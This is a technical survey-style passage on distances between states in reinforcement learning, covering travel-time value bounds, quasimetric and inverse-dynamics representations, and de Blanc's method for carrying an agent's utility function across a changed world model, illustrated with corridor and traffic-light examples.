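In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the travel bound is 1 for cells 3 and 2, 1 for cells 2 and 1, and 1.9 for cells 3 and 1. In the same order, the actual gaps for a reward in cell 3 are 1, 0.9 and 1.9, and the bisimulation distances are 5.26, 4.74 and 5.74. The difference between the bisimulation distance and the travel bound grows with the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the bisimulation distance between cells 3 and 2 is 50.25, but the travel bound is still 1.

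The calculation uses only the range of the rewards, so we can do it before choosing a reward. If we later solve cell 3 and find V∗(3) = 10, cell 2 must be worth at least 9, and no value exceeds 10.

The first inequality fails if rewards can be negative. With a reward of −1 in cell 3, the optimal values are 0, 0 and −1, and V∗(3) is less than 0.9 × V∗(2). The bound on the gap still holds, because adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every value and leaves the gaps unchanged. In general, one multiplies the bound by the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. If episodes can end, the state after the end counts as a state with its own reward, and the constant must be added to that reward too.

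Since 1 − γ^T is at most (1 − γ)T, the gap is also at most the expected travel time, whatever the discount factor. Research on long-run average reward has used bounds of this form for years. *REGAL* (2012) considers an MDP's bias, the lasting advantage of starting in one state instead of another when the agent maximises its average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias varies by at most the longest expected time to reach the best state. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) cites a result that discounted optimal values vary by at most twice as much as the bias. Together, these results bound the variation in discounted optimal values by twice the longest expected travel time, whereas the direct argument bounds it by that time alone.

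The argument also works in an environment that changes over time. In *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024), an agent that starts in the worst state tries to catch up with one that started in the best state. Once it does, it follows the same path, so it loses only the reward it could have collected while catching up.

A bound that holds for every reward will be loose for many of them. If the reward is in the middle cell, the two ends of the corridor have the same value, but the bound still allows a gap of 1.9. The bound is never below 1 for two different states, because every trip takes at least one step. It is most useful when trips are short compared with the agent's horizon. For states 22 steps apart, it allows a gap of 9.0 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, but only 19.8 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

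The guarantee about value is weaker still when the agent can travel in only one direction. If an agent can jump off a ledge but can't climb back, the value at the bottom sets a lower limit on the value at the top but no upper limit, so the top may be worth 10 when the bottom is worth 0.

### Learning travel times from recorded trips

In a large environment nobody can compute the best policy for every pair of states, so researchers train networks on recorded trajectories. Myers and colleagues' 2024 method starts with contrastive learning, in which a network is given a state, an action and a batch of candidate states, and learns to pick the candidate that the agent actually visited later. The trained network's score for a candidate depends on how likely the agent is to reach it and how common it is. Subtracting the score for an agent already at the candidate removes the effect of how common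 the candidate is and leaves the distance.

The last stage of the network compares two vectors x and y by adding their ordinary distance to the largest amount by which any coordinate of x exceeds the corresponding coordinate of y. This formula obeys the triangle inequality and can give different distances from x to y and from y to x. If one recording leads from a to b and another from b to c, the learned distance from a to c cannot exceed the sum of the learned distances from a to b and from b to c, even if no recording covers the whole trip. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the method reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. On one of the largest mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, it succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for contrastive learning without the triangle inequality.

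These distances measure travel time under the policy that made the recordings. A better policy would arrive sooner, so the distances overestimate the shortest travel time, which makes the value bound looser but still valid.

Wang and colleagues try to learn the lengths of the shortest trips directly. Their method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), pushes all states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded transition no greater than the time that transition takes. In the corridor, neighbouring cells can be at most 1 apart, so the triangle inequality limits the distance between cells 1 and 3 to 2, and maximizing that distance gives exactly 2. On Mountain Car, where gravity makes trips downhill quicker than trips uphill, QRL scored 85.6 out of 100 at reaching nine different states, compared with 73.3 for the same method with a symmetric distance.

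QRL assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. Recordings from state A would contain transitions to both B and C, so QRL would place each at most one step from A, as if the agent could choose between them. That distance is too short for the value bound to hold. If the agent earns 1 per step in B and nothing elsewhere, B is worth 10 and A is worth 4.5. A one-step distance would allow their values to differ by at most 1, while the temporal distance gives the correct difference of 5.5.

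Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, handles chance by adding two conditions to the contrastive method. The distance from a state to that state paired with any action must be zero, since the agent is free to choose the action. By the triangle inequality, a state is then no further from the goal than its best action is. The second condition averages the discount over the possible next states:

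e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[ e^(−d(s′, g)) ], where s′ is the state that follows s under action a.

They prove that repeatedly imposing these conditions leads to the optimal distance if the recordings cover every state and action. In a robot maze with random teleporters, TMD succeeded 49.6% of the time and QRL 2.3%. In a simpler teleporter maze, TMD succeeded 29.3% of the time, but a method that doesn't use the triangle inequality succeeded 44.4% of the time.

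Long trips remained difficult. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), which replaces the next state in the second condition with a state several steps later in the same recording. Information about a distant goal then spreads faster, but the method relies more on the policy that made the recordings, so the paper's theorem guarantees only a policy at least as good as that one. The table gives success rates in percent on the paper's 95 simulated tasks, and on two maze tasks where the training recordings were short pieces of longer routes. HIQL is a hierarchical method that chooses subgoals and does not use a quasimetric.

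| Method | All tasks | Point robot, giant maze | Four-legged robot, colossal maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQE | 36.3 | 59.2 | 27.6 |
| HIQL | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TMD | 13.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| QRL | 9.8 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Contrastive method of 2024 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 0.2 |

Crossing the colossal maze can take 4,000 steps. HIQL did better than MQE on most of the tasks that required handling objects from camera images. With a real robot arm, MQE moved two objects in sequence in 10 of 15 trials, while the next-best method did so in 6. MQE also moved four objects in sequence in 2 of 15 trials, and no other method succeeded at this.

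In *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2026) leave the trained network unchanged but use its estimates only over short distances. They choose landmark states from the recordings, connect pairs that the network places close together, and estimate a long trip by the shortest route through the landmarks. On giant mazes this raised the success rates of two quasimetric networks from 0–7% to 96–100%. Their planner and the distances it uses differ from MQE's, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. A symmetric network improved too, but only to 39–54% in the giant maze with the four-legged robot. On a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which discs move in one direction around the pegs, the symmetric network could do no better than chance at telling which of two opposite trips was longer.

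The accompanying theorem guarantees much less accuracy than the experiments showed. If landmarks are 5 steps apart and short distances are accurate to half a step, the theorem still allows an estimate as high as 340 for a trip of 100 steps. It also requires the graph to include connections at least three times as long as the landmark spacing, but the maze experiments allowed only twice the spacing. The method estimates the smallest number of actions that could possibly suffice, which assumes good luck if moves are random. Like QRL's distance from A to B, this number can be too small for the value bound to hold.

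Other papers from 2026 differ in what their learned distances mean. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses the unit of the definition above, so an agent at distance d from a goal discounts it by e^(−d). It fits the distances to measured arrival times and, for pairs of states without a measured time, assumes only a minimum number of steps. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) also fixes a local time scale, then extends it to distant goals. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) trains a symmetric distance only on which of two later states came first. This distance can be enough to guide a planner, but it has no fixed relation to the number of steps, so it cannot be used in the value bound.

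The same caution applies to the success rates, because an agent reaches its goal if the distances rank its actions correctly, but a bound on values depends on the magnitudes of the distances.

### States with no path between them

Suppose a building contains two identical copies of the corridor with no door between them. No policy takes an agent from one copy to the other, so E[γ^T] is 0 and the distance is infinite. The bound on the gap in value is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10, which we knew already. If both copies have the same reward, the bisimulation metric puts each cell in one copy at distance zero from the matching cell in the other, and their values are equal. Travel time doesn't capture this similarity because it only measures whether an agent can get from one state to another.

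The same problem arises between states of two separate models. If an agent replaces its three-cell model with a four-cell one, it cannot walk from a cell of the old model to a cell of the new one, so every distance between the two models is infinite, in both directions and for every reward. These distances therefore can't be used to decide whether old cell 3 should be matched with new cell 4, which has the same wall, or with new cell 3, which has the same number. The reward-free bound is thus vacuous when a reward has to be transferred from one state space to another.

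This problem may not be visible in a trained network's output. A network that measures distance between finite vectors gives a finite number for any two input states, including states in unconnected rooms. Steccanella and colleagues' landmark graph does return infinity when no chain of short connections links two landmarks, provided the network has not wrongly placed two unconnected states close together.

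Travel time is more useful when a designer has left part of a single, connected model without a reward. Suppose the four-cell corridor gives a reward of 1 in cell 3 and 0 in cells 1 and 2, and the designer has yet to choose a reward between 0 and 1 for cell 4. Even if that reward is 0, cell 3 is worth 5.26, so cell 4, one step away, is worth at least 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 whatever the designer chooses. If the reward is 1, cell 4 is worth 10. The designer can therefore rule out values below 4.74 before choosing the reward, but still has to choose it.

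One could also connect two separate models by adding an imaginary action that takes the agent from old cell 3 into the new corridor. The closest match to old cell 3 is then whichever new cell the action leads to, whether that is cell 3 or cell 4. The distances therefore only repeat the correspondence that the designer assumed when placing the connection.

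## Comparing states by what actions can change

Travel time between two unconnected rooms is infinite, even if the agent's actions have the same effects in both. A distance based on those effects can put matching cells of the two rooms close together and, like travel time, needs no reward. To build such a distance, researchers usually start with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that took the agent from one state to the next.

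### Predicting the action from its effect

The inverse model sees only the vectors, or codes, that an encoder ψ gives to two successive states. The codes must therefore contain enough of what the action changed to identify it, but they can leave out the rest. Suppose a state consists of a part k that the agent controls and a part u that changes on its own, and neither part affects the other. If the agent acted at random while collecting the data, Bayes' rule gives

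P(a | s, s′) = P(k′ | k, a) / Σ P(k′ | k, b), with the sum running over all actions b.

The probability of moving from u to u′ cancels, so knowing u doesn't improve the prediction. An encoder trained to keep as little information as possible will drop u. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trained an encoder this way on images of two dots, one moved by the agent and the other moving at random. The codes had 64 coordinates but varied in essentially two directions, which matches the two coordinates of the controlled dot.

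If the policy that collected the data reacted to u, u would help predict the action, and the encoder might keep u. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) finds a related problem when distractors vary together with things the agent influences, and removes it by randomising the actions.

### Why one step is not enough

An encoder could give the nine cells of a corridor the codes X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z. A move from X to Y, from Y to Z or from Z to X is always a step to the right, and the reverse moves are steps to the left. An agent that stays in X has walked into the left-hand wall, and one that stays in Z has walked into the right-hand wall. Three codes are enough to predict every action perfectly, so the prediction task does not require the encoder to distinguish cells 1, 4 and 7. If the reward is 1 in cell 9 and γ = 0.9, the optimal values of those cells are 4.30, 5.90 and 8.10.

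*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem on a ring of six cells and reports it in a real robot arm. The arm moved at random among nine positions in front of a television and flashing lights while a camera took 14,000 pictures. A classifier could recover the arm's position from the one-step encoder's codes 86.75% of the time. The encoder had merged the three positions in the middle row.

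Their method, AC-State, predicts the first action of a trip from the starting state and the state k steps later, for many values of k, and uses the smallest set of codes that allows the best possible prediction. In the nine-cell corridor, three steps right from cell 4 lead to cell 7 and three steps left lead to cell 1, so predicting the first step now requires different codes for cells 1 and 7. With AC-State, the classifier's accuracy on the robot arm rose to 99.83%.

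Looking several steps ahead can still fail. If the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps, Lamb and colleagues took D steps of lookahead to be enough. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives a four-state counterexample and proves that the number of steps needed can grow with D². If the agent can return to a state only at regular intervals, such as every second step, lookahead of any length may be insufficient. The paper's fix is to look up to 2D² + D steps ahead and also require that the next code be predictable from the current code and action.

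### The action-bisimulation distance

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, keep the one-step model and extend it with the recursion of a bisimulation metric. They first train ψ on randomly chosen actions by minimising

−log f(a | ψ(s), ψ(s′)) + β( ‖ψ(s)‖₁ + ‖ψ(s′)‖₁ ),

where f is the probability that the inverse model gives to the action actually taken, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The β term penalises large entries, which pushes the encoder to drop anything that doesn't help the prediction. The gap between codes then takes the place of the reward gap:

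d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c · Eₐ[ W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ].

Here Eₐ is the average over all actions, whereas the original bisimulation metric takes the maximum. The equation still has exactly one solution, by the same contraction argument.

In the nine-cell corridor, cells 1 and 4 have the same code. An agent that goes left from cell 1 stays there, while one that goes left from cell 4 reaches cell 3. Cells 1 and 3 have different codes, so d(1, 4) is positive. The distance can therefore depend on a wall that is still several steps away from the agent.

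The recursion can only add up differences that the one-step codes already contain. Suppose we join the ends of the corridor to make a ring and keep the codes. Cells 1 and 4 still have the same code, and every action now takes them to two cells that also share a code, so the distance between cells 1 and 4 is zero. With a reward of 1 in cell 1, their optimal values are 5.26 and 3.84. AC-State would separate them because it has to distinguish three-step trips in opposite directions.

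To use the distance with images, Rudolph and colleagues train a second encoder φ to match it, much as DBC does with the on-policy metric. The loss is the average over pairs of states of

| ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁ − d(s, t) |.

A learned model again predicts the next vectors, and a slowly updated copy of φ keeps the targets stable. None of this training uses a reward. The agent then starts from φ to learn its task, and keeps adjusting φ using the reward.

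### Tests with distracting backgrounds

In one test by Rudolph and colleagues, a point robot had to reach the centre of a 15-metre square containing 20 randomly placed obstacles. They trained the encoders on 250,000 random transitions and then let the agent learn for seven million steps, with five random seeds. In a second version, video clips replaced the plain background. The videos had little effect on learning with action-bisimulation, but they greatly affected learning with a one-step inverse model, a multi-step inverse model, or encoders trained without actions. Images that were close under action-bisimulation showed the robot in the same place with similar obstacles nearby, while images that were close under the multi-step model had similar backgrounds.

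The recursion seems to have made learning faster without improving the final scores. For the point robot, the paper lists −30.8 for action-bisimulation and −29.7 for the one-step model, without specifying the background. Most other methods scored about −128, in episodes of 128 steps. In a grid world, action-bisimulation scored −14.3 and the one-step model scored −12.6. In a photorealistic house simulator, they scored 0.775 and 0.772, respectively.

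Several methods from 2026 build inverse dynamics into world models, which predict the next code and use it for planning. Ivashkov and colleagues rely on a one-step inverse model alone to stop all codes from becoming equal. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, split each code into 128 coordinates for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. The inverse model and the planner use only the first part, and training penalises the encoder if the second part reveals the action.

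The table compares CF-JEPA with the model of Ivashkov and colleagues (SMWM) and with LeWM, which has no inverse model. It gives success rates in percent when two coloured rectangles appeared in the image.

| Task | CF-JEPA | SMWM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 48 | 10 | 7 |
| Pushing a block | 87 | 86 | 1 |
| Moving a cube | 85 | 84 | 42 |
| Navigating two rooms | 95 | 98 | 33 |

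The separate coordinates made a large difference only in the reaching task. With more rectangles, however, SMWM fell to 27% at pushing and 46% at navigating, compared with 57% and 82% for CF-JEPA. Without distractors, LeWM scored highest at reaching and pushing, with 86% and 96%, while CF-JEPA scored 61% and 78%. CF-JEPA did better at pushing with two distractors than with none, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

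These tests did not include action-bisimulation, and they measured planning towards a goal image instead of learning from a reward, so they don't show which method is better. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) is closer in form. It keeps the recursion over transitions but drops the reward term, because predicting the reward added almost nothing in its navigation task. Without a ground cost, the recursion makes every distance zero, so the method needs another training term to keep the vectors apart.

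### A traffic light the agent cannot affect

An agent controls a car waiting at a traffic light. It can wait, which earns nothing, or drive across, which earns 1 if the light is green and −1 if it is red. After crossing, it stays on the other side and earns nothing more. The light changes colour with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

If the light is green, the agent should drive at once, so V∗(green) = 1. If it is red, the agent should wait:

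V∗(red) = 0.9 × [ 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V∗(red) ], so V∗(red) = 0.09/0.19 = 0.47.

The bisimulation metric with c = 0.9 puts the two states at distance 2, which is the reward gap for driving.

The action-bisimulation distance between the two states is zero. The inverse model depends only on whether the car has crossed, so the one-step codes are equal. After any action, the two cars are again in the same place and at most the colour of the light differs, so the recursion has no differences to add.

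An agent that sees only these codes can't make up for the loss by choosing its actions well. If both colours are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely at every later step. Whenever the agent drives, it earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it earns nothing on average. An agent that sees the light earns 0.74 on average.

Rudolph and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the data come from random actions and ψ keeps only the minimum information needed to predict those actions, the learned vectors contain no information about features that neither respond to actions nor affect anything that does. This is why the method ignores background videos, but it also means that the vectors omit the state of a traffic light.

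Features that limit movement are different. If a barrier came down with the red light, driving would leave the car where it was, and the encoder would need information about the barrier to interpret the car's lack of movement. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also distinguishes uncontrollable features that affect what the agent can do from those that don't.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that uncontrollable features relevant to the reward "must be incorporated into the representation after it is learned". Their example is the location of a goal, which the agent can't move. In their experiments, they always placed the goal in the centre of the image because otherwise the agent would have had to relearn its location from the reward. They suggest adjusting the encoder during the task, as they did, or adding a reward-based bisimulation metric.

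In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) had already proved that inverse models may not retain enough information to act optimally. They also used a traffic light as an example, and tested the problem in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. The inverse model's codes didn't record the fruit's position accurately, and agents using them learned more slowly and scored lower. Requiring the codes to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the problem, because two states can earn the same reward now and lead to different rewards later.

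In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) isolates the effect using small images with a patch that is randomly light or dark at each step. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the patch. When the encoder was trained with an inverse model on random actions, a classifier could read the patch from the codes only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding rewards to the training raised this to 100%, even when only 5% of the transitions had rewards. With rewards for 2%, it was 77%.

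The inverse model also retained the patch perfectly when the data came from an agent that usually chose the correct action, because the patch then helped predict the action. But such data already contain information about the reward, since someone has to know which actions are correct.

### What the reward must satisfy

Lamb and colleagues state the assumption that avoids the problem: if the reward doesn't depend on the uncontrollable part of the state, the controllable part is enough for optimal behaviour. This applies to a representation that keeps everything the agent controls. A numerical bound from the action-bisimulation distance requires the rewards to vary smoothly with the one-step codes. For some constant L and every action, we need

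|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| ≤ L ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁.

If c is also at least γ, the induction used for the bisimulation metric gives

|V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ (L/(1 − c)) · d(s, t), where π chooses every action with equal probability.

Because the distance averages over actions, the bound holds for an agent that acts at random, but it can fail for the optimal value V∗. Suppose the agent on the one-way ledge mentioned earlier can stay or jump, and earns 1 per step on top and nothing on the ground. Let the codes of the two states differ by 1, with L = 1 and c = γ = 0.9. The bound is then 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, which equals the gap in value for an agent that acts at random. An optimal agent stays on the ledge, so the gap in V∗ is 10. Replacing the average in the distance with a maximum over actions gives a valid bound for V∗, and in this example that bound is also 10.

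A reward can violate the condition on the codes even when the agent fully controls its position. A reward in cell 9 of the corridor does so for every L, because cell 9 has the same code as cells 3 and 6. Rudolph and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a corner of the screen shows the last action taken. The encoder may then learn to use only that corner and ignore the agent's position.

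Both versions of the assumption are about the reward, so knowing the dynamics isn't enough to confirm them. Suppose a designer has assigned rewards for the crossing only when the light is red. The designer can compute the action-bisimulation distance without circularity before choosing the remaining rewards. But the distance between red and green is zero, and if the designer gives driving on green the same reward as driving on red, the agent will be penalised for crossing on green. Such cases may be common, since *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) notes that uncontrollable factors often influence rewards. Its method models those factors separately instead of discarding them.

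## Matching two models by their dynamics and observations

A distance built from actions alone leaves out the traffic light, even though the driver can see its colour. Observations can add this kind of information and, like actions, don't require a reward. De Blanc used actions and observations together to carry an agent's goal from an old model of the world to a new one. The goal is a utility function, which gives each state of the old model a number, much like a reward for being in that state.

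### Two maps between the models

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. The two models have the same actions and observations but different states. The old model has a matrix of transition probabilities T₀ˣ for each action x and a matrix of observation probabilities A₀. The new model's matrices are T₁ˣ and A₁.

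A map φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, and despite its name it need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, one can use either model to predict the other. To predict the effect of action x in a new state, one translates the state into the old model with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The maps should therefore satisfy four conditions as nearly as possible:

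φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

(De Blanc's printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes in the observation terms, but his text gives the conditions above.)

He measures the errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the true distribution and Q the prediction. If P gives probability 1 to one outcome, the divergence is −log of the probability that Q gives to that outcome. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if Q gives probability zero to what actually happens. The score of a pair of maps is the sum of these divergences over all states, for every action and for the observations, in both directions. A hill-climbing program searches for the pair with the lowest score.

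The program can find φ without using the utility of any state, so the method is not circular. Once φ is fitted, each new state gets the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it.

### A corridor with a fifth cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

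De Blanc ran the program from 10 random starting points, found several local optima and kept the best. The table shows the resulting φ and the utilities it gives the new cells, first for de Blanc's goal and then for two other utility functions.

| New cell | Matching old cells | Goal at the right end | Goal in old cell 3 | Old utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
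| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent now aims for the new right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. If its goal had been old cell 3, it would aim for new cell 4, next to the right end. That would be wrong if the designer meant the third cell from the left.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two end cells, but new cells 2 and 4 return to themselves with probability 0.715, and new cell 3 with probability only 0.276. Some loss is unavoidable because the translation passes through a model with four states, which limits the sum of the five return probabilities to at most 4. Here they add up to 3.71.

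### Why the fit is not trivial

Without a reward, the bisimulation metric is zero everywhere. Bisimulation then requires only that related states lead to related states, which holds if we relate every state to every other. De Blanc's conditions are stricter, because the translated prediction must give the right next cell, and a map that merges all the cells loses this information. If φ and φ⁻¹ each give the same distribution whatever the starting cell, they score at least 36, using natural logarithms, while the fitted maps score about 6.9.

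Most of that 6.9 comes from mapping five cells to four. For example, moving right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3. The translation maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, moves right to old cell 3, and then applies φ⁻¹, which gives new cell 3 with probability 0.283 and new cell 4 with probability 0.715. This move therefore adds −log 0.283 = 1.26 to the score.

The fit also relies on labels that the two models share. It compares "right" in one model with "right" in the other, and penalises φ for matching a cell where the agent sees the right end with a cell where it doesn't.

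### The mirror image

Suppose the actions and observations have no names, so the program may pair them across the models in any way. We can then reverse the fitted maps, so that new cell 1 gets the match that new cell 5 had, new cell 2 gets the one that new cell 4 had, and so on. We also pair "left" in the old model with "right" in the new one and vice versa, and swap the observations at the two ends in the same way. Every prediction is now the mirror image of an earlier one, so the score has the same terms and still totals 6.9. But old cell 4 now corresponds to new cell 1, so the agent's goal has moved to the left end.

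In this corridor, keeping the names of either the actions or the observations is enough to rule out the mirror image. If the actions keep their names, the reversed maps predict that going left from new cell 5 leaves the agent in place. It actually leads to new cell 4, so the score is infinite. If the observations keep their names, the reversed maps predict a view of the left end where the agent sees the right end. A sensor that reported only "wall" or "no wall" could not distinguish the two ends. In the ring, rotations preserve the action labels, so only a distinctive observation could determine the position of the goal.

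De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and to be an isomorphism (an exact structural match) whenever one exists. If the models are symmetric, there are several isomorphisms between them, and this requirement doesn't determine which one to use.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, describe the same limitation in a method for imitating an expert that has a different body. Since there is no direct way to compare the states of the two bodies, the method compares distances within each space. It looks for a coupling u of the situations that the expert and the imitator visit, and minimises

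Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where x and x′ are the expert's situations, y and y′ the imitator's, and d_E and d_A the distances within each space. The square root of the minimum is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

Their theorem assumes that some distance-preserving map between the two spaces also preserves rewards, transitions and starting positions. Minimising the Gromov–Wasserstein distance then gives a policy that is isometric to an optimal one, meaning that a one-to-one map between the situations the two policies visit preserves all distances. Such a policy need not be optimal. In the three-cell corridor with the reward in cell 3 and γ = 0.9, an expert that starts in the middle and goes right earns 9, while an imitator that starts there and goes left earns nothing, even though the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them is zero.

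Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds an optimal policy only up to such maps, which include reflections. They report that running it with different random seeds can find an optimal one. But picking out the right run requires knowing the reward in the imitator's space. Zhu and colleagues mention an alternative for cases where some matching pairs are known. In the corridor, knowing that the two right-hand ends correspond would rule out the mirror image.

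### Labels in place of rewards

Researchers used labels to define distances before there was a bisimulation metric for MDPs, and Ferns and colleagues built on that work. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999), in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, study processes in which each state accepts a label, such as "left", with some probability and otherwise refuses it. Like the bisimulation metric, their distance is the largest gap over a set of functions built up from the constant function 1, but the rule for a label a contains no reward:

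(⟨a⟩f)(s) = c Σ k_a(s, t) f(t), with the sum running over all next states t,

where k_a(s, t) is the probability that s accepts a and moves to t.

If one process accepts the label a with probability p, another accepts it with probability q, and both then stop, their distance is c|p − q|. If both must first accept another label, and always do, the distance is c²|p − q|. Differences in acceptance probability therefore act like differences in reward, and the metric discounts them in the same way. If every state always accepts every label, all distances are zero, as they are in an MDP without rewards.

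We can apply this distance to the three-cell and four-cell corridors if we assume that moving into a wall is impossible, rather than a move that leaves the agent in place. With c = 0.9, old cell 3 is at distance 0.73 from new cell 4 and 0.9 from each of the other new cells. The agent cannot move right from old cell 3 or new cell 4, and the shortest sequence that distinguishes them is three moves to the left, which is possible only in the longer corridor. Copying the reward from the nearest old cell would therefore put the reward by the right-hand wall, as in de Blanc's example. If we swap "left" and "right" in one of the corridors, old cell 3 is closest to new cell 1 instead.

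Desharnais and colleagues also compare models of different sizes. In their example, a producer puts packets into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The distance between a system with a k-place buffer and one with an unlimited buffer is proportional to (cpr)ᵏ, where r is the probability that the producer gets a turn and p the probability that it then produces a packet. For c = 0.9, p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, each extra place reduces the distance by 64%.

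Labels can also belong to states, as de Blanc's observations do. Van Breugel (2016), in *Concurrent Probabilistic Systems*, sets the distance between two states to 1 if their labels differ, and otherwise to the transport cost between their next-state distributions. For an MDP, we can use a ground cost g that is 0 for equal observations and 1 for different ones:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ g(s, t) + c · W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ].

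The usual induction gives |V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ L · d(s, t) if the reward depends only on the observation, no two rewards differ by more than L, and c is at least γ. The first condition holds for a reward at the right end of the five-cell corridor, but not for a reward in cell 3, which looks the same to the agent as cells 2 and 4.

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) base the ground cost on an agent's actions. They compare two runs of a language-model agent that start from the same conversation. At each turn, a classifier compares the two actions, which may be messages or tool calls. The cost is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The discounted sum of these costs is the conversation's distance from itself. As in MICo, this distance need not be zero, because the agent acts at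 random. If it is 0.1, the agent's next action has at least an 80% probability of falling in a single class of equivalent actions.

Abichandani and colleagues then trained agents to reduce this distance. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the measured divergence fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on one set of tasks but stayed at about 0.87 on another. On one task from the second set, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and its standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, so the agent failed more consistently. They acknowledge that their distance cannot distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

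### Replies to de Blanc and later attempts

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter called it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. In the corridor, at least, there is a good reason for the order he chose. With the order reversed, any prediction that gives some probability to a wrong outcome makes the divergence infinite. A four-cell model cannot reproduce five cells exactly, so the divergence would be infinite for every pair of maps.

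Colthurst (2013) raised two other objections. He would take φ as given, because the evidence that leads an agent to replace its old model usually also shows how the new model corresponds to it. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities.

His larger objection is that the translated utility may not be what the agent wants. Suppose a line of 10 positions turns out to have 100, φ sends each new position x to x/10 rounded down, and the old utility of a position was its number. The new utility is then a staircase that jumps at every tenth position, while a smooth slope such as x/10 seems more sensible. Colthurst proposes a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetric and simple ones. The agent would adopt the most probable function whose average over the new states matching each old state equals the old utility. (His own slope just misses this condition,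 since it averages 0.45 over the first ten positions instead of 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this.)

A commenter replied that φ is stochastic, so the new utility need not jump. The last column of the corridor table partly supports this, since the utility rises by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which is smoother than a staircase but less even than four steps of 0.75. Symmetry remains a problem either way, because if φ is one-to-one, as in the ring, the averaging condition already fixes every utility and Colthurst's prior cannot correct a wrong rotation.

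*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) defines the reward on states described by their observable consequences, meaning the probabilities of all future observations under every course of action. This description makes sense in any model with the same actions and observations, so the reward needs no translation between such models. The essay proves that for every reward of this kind there is an experiment that estimates it without bias. However, two states that no experiment can tell apart must have the same reward.

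A designer who starts with a reward on one model still has to restate it in this form. In the three-cell corridor, "the agent sees the right end" and "the agent first sees the left end after two steps left" both describe cell 3. In the four-cell corridor, the first description fits cell 4 and the second fits cell 3.

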